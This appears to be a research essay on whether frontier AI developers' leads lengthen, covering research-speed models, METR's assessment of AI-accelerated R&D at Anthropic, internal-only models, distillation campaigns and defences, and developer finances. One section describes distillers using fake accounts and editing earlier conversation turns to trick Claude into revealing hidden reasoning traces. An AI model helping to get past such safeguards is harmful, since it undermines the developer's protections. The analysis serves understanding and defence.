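In this calibration, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a speed of 0.13 corresponds to less than 2% of the leader's compute, and a speed of 0.71 corresponds to half. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and even SpaceXAI had about a third, so the bottom half of the table is probably a better guide to the largest AI companies than Gan's main case. If one of them stopped, a rival six months behind could catch up in about six months without copying anything.

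Leaders don't usually stop, of course. If the leader keeps moving at speed *v*, the gap settles at the size where both companies advance equally fast. The time lead is then:

time lead = (1 − a/v) / δ

The next table starts from the same example and changes one or more of the speeds.

| Change | Long-run gap | Long-run time lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 points | 6 months |
| Leader's research twice as fast | 13.5 points | 6.75 months |
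| Both companies' research twice as fast | 12 points | 6 months |
| Both companies' research and diffusion twice as fast | 6 points | 3 months |
| Leader's research twice as fast, diffusion half as fast | 27 points | 13.5 months |

Doubling the leader's research speed more than doubles the gap but adds less than a month to the time lead, because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy. The time lead can't exceed 1/δ, or 7.5 months in this example, however fast the leader goes. Slower diffusion lengthens the time lead much more than faster research does.

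Part of Kokotajlo's original argument still holds. If everyone's research doubles in speed and diffusion doesn't get faster, the leader stays six months ahead, but those six months contain twice as much progress. They could contain far more during a takeoff. In Gan's baseline, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but it covers the second half of that range in the last three months. A follower exactly six months behind when the leader finished would have covered only about 29% of the range.

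The ceiling on the time lead depends on Gan's assumption that followers absorb the same fraction of any gap, however wide. This may overstate how much followers catch up. A company that lacks the chips to use what it learns would absorb less, and the leader could then pull further away.

### Is AI speeding up one developer or all of them?

The best evidence that AI is speeding up a particular developer's research comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving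 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

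METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the key parts of model training without human involvement.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation suggests that Anthropic thinks it has methods or findings its rivals could use and don't yet have.

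Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In an August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. In an amended share-sale filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

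Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods used. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If methods normally supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

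Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra put the initial requirement at four to nine times. She then raised her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about twelve times.

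A company that could multiply its researchers' work like this would have good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli counted all the compute used in research. He took progress to be proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect on a log scale. As a rough check, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

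A trailing rival with willing investors can buy compute for experiments, but not access to a model that Anthropic hasn't released.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and greater organisational investment.

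Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because AI could be doing a lot of useful work while the overall pace stays the same, especially if new ideas are getting harder to find. Google's position may also have changed in a month, and an executive has reasons to sound more upbeat in an interview than his company does in a safety report.

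If Anthropic had doubled its pace and Google hadn't, Anthropic should be pulling away from Google. The evidence is too weak to establish this, because Google assessed itself, METR relied on Anthropic's data, and the two companies used different indexes. The comparison with OpenAI also makes a runaway lead look less likely, because if AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in the spring of 2026, it was helping a follower catch up.

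Some speed-ups reach every developer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024, though progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. OpenAI's rivals soon had reasoning models too. Coding agents can have a similar effect, because any developer can use the ones on sale. In Kokotajlo's comparison, reasoning models and coding agents would both be part of the wind.

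### Models that stay inside the company

A model that only its developer can use gives that developer an advantage its rivals don't share. The public record may therefore miss a speed-up that matters to the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), pointed out that a single jump in capability, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from Anthropic's released models alone. Including its recent internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

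Developers may soon keep more of their best models to themselves. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

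Once a model is on sale, rivals can learn from its behaviour and outputs and use it in their own research. If the developer keeps the model internal, rivals lose most of these opportunities and have to rely on leaks, rumours and staff who change jobs, while the developer can still use the model to make further discoveries. Withholding a model for safety reasons would therefore increase the share of ideas that the leader keeps to itself.

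The effect could be large. The table uses the version of Kokotajlo's model described above, with a leader that has 40% of the world's research capacity. It shows how the leader's long-run advantage depends on the fraction of its discoveries it keeps secret.

| Discoveries the leader hoards | Leader's ideas as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 3.0 |

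Most of the increase comes at the end of the table, because each discovery that leaks also helps everyone else make more. Perfect secrecy is unrealistic, so the last row is best read as a limit. Partial secrecy has a smaller effect in Gan's model, where halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the time a follower needs to catch a halted leader from 12 to 14.9 months.

Kokotajlo included the revenue lost through secrecy among the forces that shorten a lead. A company that doesn't sell its innovations earns less, and competitors that do sell theirs may overtake it. An internal model can improve the products a developer sells, but it brings in no subscriptions of its own, and the developer still has to pay for compute. The developer would have to expect faster research to make up for the lost revenue, or find investors willing to wait.

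If OpenAI and Anthropic both held back their best models, each would lose the chance to learn from the other. Smaller developers would probably lose more, since they do less research of their own. The two leaders might therefore move further ahead of everyone else without either moving ahead of the other.

### What would show a lead lengthening

Some of the information needed to detect this is starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and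 safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment.

Measurements like these show how quickly one company is changing. To find out whether a lead is lengthening, we would need the dates on which different companies reached the same level of capability, counting internal models as well as released ones. The figures below are invented.

| Capability score | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it | Time lead |
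|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | January | May | 4 months |
| 180 | April | October | 6 months |
| 190 | June | February | 8 months |

The leader in this example is speeding up, since it takes three months to gain the first ten points and two to gain the next ten. But only the last column shows that its lead is lengthening. If the follower had reached the last two scores in August and October, the lead would have stayed at four months even though the leader sped up just as much.

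Release dates alone could be misleading. If the leader waited longer before each release, it would seem to be losing ground even while its internal lead grew. A follower would also seem to be catching up if it started releasing its models sooner, even if its research was no faster.

It would also help to know how long a new training method takes to reach other companies. If that delay grew while the leader's research accelerated, the time lead would probably grow too. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but couldn't publish them. An evaluator with access to several developers could publish the dates when each one reached a given score or adopted a method already in use elsewhere, without revealing how the method works.

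## How much do followers gain by copying?

Besides the routes of diffusion already described, a follower can hire the leader's staff, or steal its methods or its models' weights (their trained parameters). The routes differ in how much the follower gains and in whether the leader can also use them to copy the follower.

| Route | What the follower gets | How fast | Can the leader copy back? |
|---|---|---|---|
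| Published work | Methods the author chose to reveal | Days | Yes |
| Staff who move | Experience, including of what failed | From their first day | Only by hiring the follower's staff |
| Inference from a product | Proof that something works, and hints about how | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Distillation | Some of the stronger model's skills | Within days of a release | Rarely, because its own model is stronger |
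| Theft | The method or the finished model | At once | Only by stealing too |

These speeds are rough, and they leave out the time a follower then needs to train its own model.

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* asks whether copying can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. MiniMax and Z.ai were in roughly this position in 2025, when their combined compute spending was less than a tenth of Anthropic's. Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller company more, since a saving both companies share leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

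### Papers, people and guesses

DeepSeek has published some useful methods, including MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs, and GRPO, a simpler form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Large developers can use these methods too. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, as did the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. A small company that publishes its best ideas may therefore help the leader more than itself.

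Followers can gain unpublished knowledge by hiring staff from the leaders. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a smaller French developer, but many academics have also joined companies with far more compute. Higher pay probably helps the leaders attract staff. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The leaders may also learn more from informal conversation, since many of the largest developers are close together in the San Francisco Bay Area.

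A follower can also learn a lot from a product whose design is secret. When Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only roughly how it worked. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, with perhaps half as much compute. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

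Reasoning models spread within months of OpenAI's o1, and some developers used several times less compute to train theirs. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real delay longer. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, but the estimate for o1 is speculative. American officials have since accused DeepSeek of using distillation for R1 as well, so the saving may not have come from clever guesswork alone.

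A follower that understood the leader's method on release day would still have to train a model. If that took three months, the leader would have three months to move further ahead. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from doing their own research.

Economists have measured how much companies in general gain from one another's research. In one estimate that Epoch AI cites, a company's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their R&D by 10%. If the same relationship held for much larger changes, a tenfold increase in other firms' R&D would make the company worth 1.6 to 2 times as much. That is far less than a tenfold gain, though market value isn't the same as AI capability.

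Stealing a model's weights could help a follower much more, because it could run the model immediately, if it had enough chips, and train it further. Anyone can legally do the same with an open-weight model, and one example shows how useful this can be. Cognition, an American coding company, built a model by starting from Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). Further training raised the score on Cognition's own coding test from 44.2% to 50.0%, within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and the resulting model cost 64% less to run.

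Stolen weights don't come with the training data, code or experience needed to build the next model, so a thief could fall behind again within months. Stolen methods take longer to turn into a model, but they can remain useful for several generations of models.

### What distillation saves

Distillation is the legal route most likely to help a follower more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. It isn't always legitimate, though, since developers can forbid it in their terms of use. The stronger model's answers are especially useful for training if they come with its reasoning trace, the working it writes before answering.

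DeepSeek used R1 to improve smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. R1's size here is the number of parameters it uses at one time.

| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
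| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. Epoch AI found that reaching a given GPQA score without distillation took several times as much pre-training compute (the compute for the first and largest stage of training), and reaching a given MATH score took hundreds of times as much or more. A follower that needs only one narrow skill can therefore save a great deal of compute.

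Savings across a broad range of skills are smaller and harder to measure. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as much training data, but distillation was only one of the techniques its makers used. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

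Epoch AI concluded that distillation probably reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. This is an informed guess, because the evidence mixes reductions in data, parameters and compute. A follower still needs its own reinforcement learning to make a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, and copying a teacher model's answers can't by itself make the follower's model better than the teacher.

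### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gave DeepSeek reasoning traces to train on, and when Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

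Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described much larger campaigns and accused seven Chinese developers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | |
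| Z.ai | | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The figures cover different periods, so the table doesn't rank the companies reliably. Better detection could also explain some of the increase. Still, the September figure for DeepSeek averages more than 860,000 exchanges a day, over five times what Anthropic attributed to it in all in February.

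The methods had also changed. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, then saving Claude's answers for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect its users' conversations with American models.

These campaigns probably collected plenty of data. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the Qwen models. If each of MiniMax's exchanges contained about 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested, 10 million of them would contain 100 billion tokens. On the same assumption, Alibaba would have collected about 1.5 trillion.

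American security agencies made similar accusations in September against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and said DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost was misleading because it left out the cost of the data.

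The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Only the older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could have helped train the original R1, which came out in January 2025.

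China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) reported the ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide. The ministry had also claimed in July that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li added that the advisory offered no evidence.

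The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic says so too. The dispute is over fake accounts and breaches of terms of use. Anthropic describes these in detail, but outsiders can't verify its counts, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports export controls and uses distillation to explain why Chinese developers have kept up despite them.

Copied capabilities can also return to the country they came from. The American agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If they are right, some of Claude's skills may have reached Cognition, an American company, through Kimi K3.

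### Making distillation harder

Anthropic defends against copying mainly by hiding Claude's full reasoning traces and now provides summaries, which are less useful for training. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, Anthropic measured the difference by training models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the traces therefore makes copying less effective, but Claude's answers still have some value to followers.

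Anthropic also stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had done to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning. Automated classifiers block other attempts and wrongly flag fewer than one request in a thousand. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and have to pay for blocked requests.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimated that the new methods had reduced the data distillers harvest by 90–99%. A determined company might still get a lot, since one per cent of 1.5 trillion tokens is 15 billion, nearly four times what DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. But matching a 2026 frontier model across many skills probably takes far more data than improving a small model at mathematics and science.

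These defences cost money because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic, 许 reported. If only one developer does this, distillers may switch to a rival. According to Anthropic, Z.ai employees switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model when stronger safeguards frustrated their attempts to copy Fable's cyber skills. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described the company's own combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

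The American agencies advised developers to go beyond blocking suspected distillers and subtly alter their answers to them, so that the data would be less useful. They also recommended that AI companies and cloud providers share information, since distillers spread their requests across many services.

The US government has been slower to punish the companies themselves. A panel of officials approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the administration still hadn't acted on the AI developers by mid-October.

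Members of Congress have instead proposed restricting the market for Chinese models. The proposed China FIREWALL Act would stop the federal government from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar listed Chinese models, and models substantially derived from them, from the Department of Defense. Neither proposal was law when Zhou wrote. Both would reduce what followers earn from copying, and an American company that built a product on a model such as Kimi K3 could lose federal customers.

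By late November, the defences seemed to be having some effect. Z.ai missed its November release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because distillation had become harder, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New American limits on renting chips abroad could delay GLM-5.5 further. But followers that can't copy as much may get better at inventing. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 in the same week, and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size.

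### Using the leader's model to build the next one

A follower can also use the leader's model to do research. Suppose the leader's model A helps to build model B, and B helps to build C. A rival that buys access to C can use it to build D without having paid for A or B. According to this fast-follower argument, AI-driven research could help the company in second place, because each model on sale benefits from all the research before it.

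Some followers already use a leading developer's model to help build their own. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and research new model designs, Z.ai used it to write training tasks and judge other models' answers, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs.

The argument is more convincing about cost than about who finishes first, because the leader also has C and had it earlier. If the leader finishes C in January and starts selling it in March, a rival that works just as quickly will finish D two months after the leader. A rival with less compute will take longer, since it can run fewer copies of C and fewer experiments. The argument applies best to a rival with roughly the leader's compute, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and much less to a start-up.

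The leader can also decide not to sell C. It could keep the model for its own researchers and lose the revenue described earlier, or sell a weaker version. It could also limit how much each customer uses, or sell specialised agents and finished products that AI helped to make. Withholding seems to work against distillation, since Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which weren't available to the public. But rivals can still distil the next-best model on sale, so withholding achieves little if another company sells something nearly as good. It would also fail if someone stole the weights.

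### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

Chinese models lag by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the gap has varied widely. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 points in September 2023. The gap fell to 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and widened to 9 by that November. A later comparison gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3 a score of 158.

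The top score rises by about 14 points a year, so a 5-point gap is a lag of roughly four months. The lag was probably longer by September 2026, when Cognition was comparing K3 with two newer American models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind in cyber skills.

We can check whether lags of this size fit Epoch AI's conclusion about distillation. Suppose the leader's compute triples every year, and so does the efficiency of its methods. A year ago, it then had a ninth of its present effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by efficiency. A follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, distillation saves it a factor *s*, and its methods are *m* months out of date. Its lag is:

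lag in months = 12 · ln(10 · 3^(m/12) / s) / ln 9

| Saving from distillation | Lag with current methods | Lag with methods six months old |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 16 months |
| 3-fold | 7 months | 10 months |
| 5-fold | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | none | 3 months |

A seven-month lag is consistent with either a threefold saving with current methods or a fivefold saving with older ones. Both are "several-fold", but the estimates rest on assumed growth rates, and Chinese developers differ greatly in how much compute they have. If the threefold case is right, defences that stopped distillation completely would lengthen the lag from seven months to 13.

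A single lag also hides big differences between tasks. Cognition published these scores for software tasks in September.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

K3 scores almost as high as the two American models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but all three are close to the maximum score. On Terminal-Bench 4, it solves fewer than half as many tasks as either of them. Distillation could be part of the reason, since Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on particular tests and less well in general. K3 could also be weaker at harder work. SCSP acknowledges that test scores can't separate what a developer copied from what it worked out for itself.

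How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends partly on which companies publish their weights. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta has wavered on releasing its own. If a leading Chinese developer stopped publishing its weights, the open-weight lag would grow even if that company's models stayed as close to the frontier as before.

These comparisons leave out models that developers keep internal, and they don't show how many customers a follower can serve. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute might build a model as good as last winter's best and still be able to serve only a small part of the market.

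## Can rivals raise money as fast as the leader earns it?

A follower that has learnt the leader's methods still has to pay for chips to use them. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI, its closest rival, raised about four times that much from investors that year. AI Learning Hub put one funding round at $122 billion, and *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes another in November.

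Such totals can overstate how much new money a company has. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May included $15 billion that Amazon and other cloud companies had already promised, according to GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Still, the largest followers have raised more than the leader earns, though small ones haven't. The $2 billion that Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence had each raised by mid-2025 would pay for less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute at its current rate of spending.

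### How outside money changes the loop

Outside capital raises a developer's reinvestment rate in the growth equation and can push that rate above 100% of revenue, as it did for Anthropic in 2025.

How outside investment affects the gap depends on which companies investors choose. Suppose the leader starts with 100 units of compute and the follower with 50. Each unit earns enough in a year to buy one more, so both companies double their compute every year. Investors also provide enough money to buy 60 units in the first year, 120 in the second and 240 in the third.

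| Who gets the outside money | Leader after three years | Follower after three years | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 800 | 400 | 2.0 |
| Both, in proportion to their compute | 1,280 | 640 | 2.0 |
| Both, in equal amounts | 1,160 | 760 | 1.5 |
| Only the leader | 1,520 | 400 | 3.8 |
| Only the follower | 800 | 1,120 | 0.7 |

Equal funding helps the follower more than the leader because the same sum is larger relative to the follower's size. If investors back only the leader, its lead nearly doubles, even though both companies earn the same from each unit of compute.

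Investors look for growth they can buy at a reasonable price, and in 2026 this at first helped a follower, Anthropic, which was still earning less than OpenAI. Epoch AI reported that lenders arranged much of the debt for Anthropic's chips and data centres early in the year, before its revenue jumped. By April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) was citing a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had fallen because Anthropic seemed more disciplined about spending. In June, the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored the quality of Anthropic's business at 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI's at 4.8. OpenAI stressed to investors how much more compute it had than Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

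A highly valued company can raise a lot of money by selling a small part of itself. Anthropic (2026) raised $91.6 billion when it listed its shares in November, plus $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which means Anthropic raised that $117.6 billion by selling about 8% of the company. OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion, could raise the same amount by selling about 9%. A start-up worth $100 billion would have to give new investors more than half of its shares to raise that much. The stock market therefore gives Anthropic a big advantage over small rivals and almost none over OpenAI.

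### Why a company's own money is usually cheaper

The finance economists Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf showed in 1984 that selling shares can be expensive even for a good company, because managers know more about the company's prospects than investors do.

Suppose an AI developer is worth either $300 billion or $100 billion. Its managers know which, but investors think the two are equally likely. The developer could spend $100 billion on data centres that would be worth $110 billion. If it sold shares in either case, investors would value it at $210 billion before adding their money, and their $100 billion would buy 32% of the shares.

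The owners of a company worth $300 billion would then hold 68% of a company worth $410 billion, or about $278 billion, so they would have been better off not building the data centres. A company worth only $100 billion would be glad to sell shares at that price, so investors learn to treat a share sale as a bad sign and offer less. A company with $100 billion of its own money can build the data centres and keep the whole $10 billion gain.

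Borrowing causes less of this trouble, because lenders are owed a fixed amount and mainly need to know whether the company will survive. But even that is hard to judge for AI developers, because they have short financial records and keep their best models and much of their research private.

A supplier's guarantee can make it easier to finance an AI developer's computing systems. According to Epoch AI, investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy systems that are built on Google's TPU chips and leased to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these systems, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee.

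On the $24 billion borrowed at 5.75%, the difference in interest comes to $660 million a year. Some of that difference arises because the guaranteed lenders also get their money back first, so the guarantee itself is worth less than $660 million a year. The $4.5 billion shows that some lenders would take the risk on Anthropic without Broadcom's help. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone hope to repeat the arrangement for other developers, including OpenAI.

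Anthropic's share sale doesn't fit Myers and Majluf's theory very well. They reason that a company with plenty of money should be reluctant to sell shares, and Anthropic already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A high share price and very large future bills probably outweighed that reluctance. Anthropic also had to publish detailed accounts before listing, so investors had less to guess about. OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

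### How much compute revenue can pay for

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The next table compares compute spending with revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Company and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Share of compute that revenue could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
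| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | 66% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 182% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | about 170% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | about $12.5 billion | about 80% |
| OpenAI, all of 2026 | about $35 billion | about $50 billion | about 70% |

The figures for OpenAI are rough. The $50 billion is what it planned to spend this year, and the quarterly figure is a quarter of that. The $35 billion is based on the assumption that revenue was about $6 billion in the first quarter and will be $12.5 billion in the fourth. The figures for Anthropic are also somewhat uncertain. Kahn reported that the company spent $9.7 billion on research compute in the first half of the year, which is more than the $8.9 billion EconoTimes gave for all its compute. The larger number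 may include other research costs.

Revenue also has to pay for staff and other costs. Anthropic's costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, of which about $7.5 billion wasn't compute. That left about $9.5 billion of revenue for a compute bill of nearly $10 billion. But the other costs included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, and revenue was enough to cover all the costs apart from that charge.

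Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter came from an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. Mowshowitz worked out from the original filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it.

OpenAI depends more on investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company was still far from profitable.

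Reports of OpenAI's revenue seem to disagree. The company told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion a year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put the annual rate at about $50 billion, both at the end of November and two months earlier.

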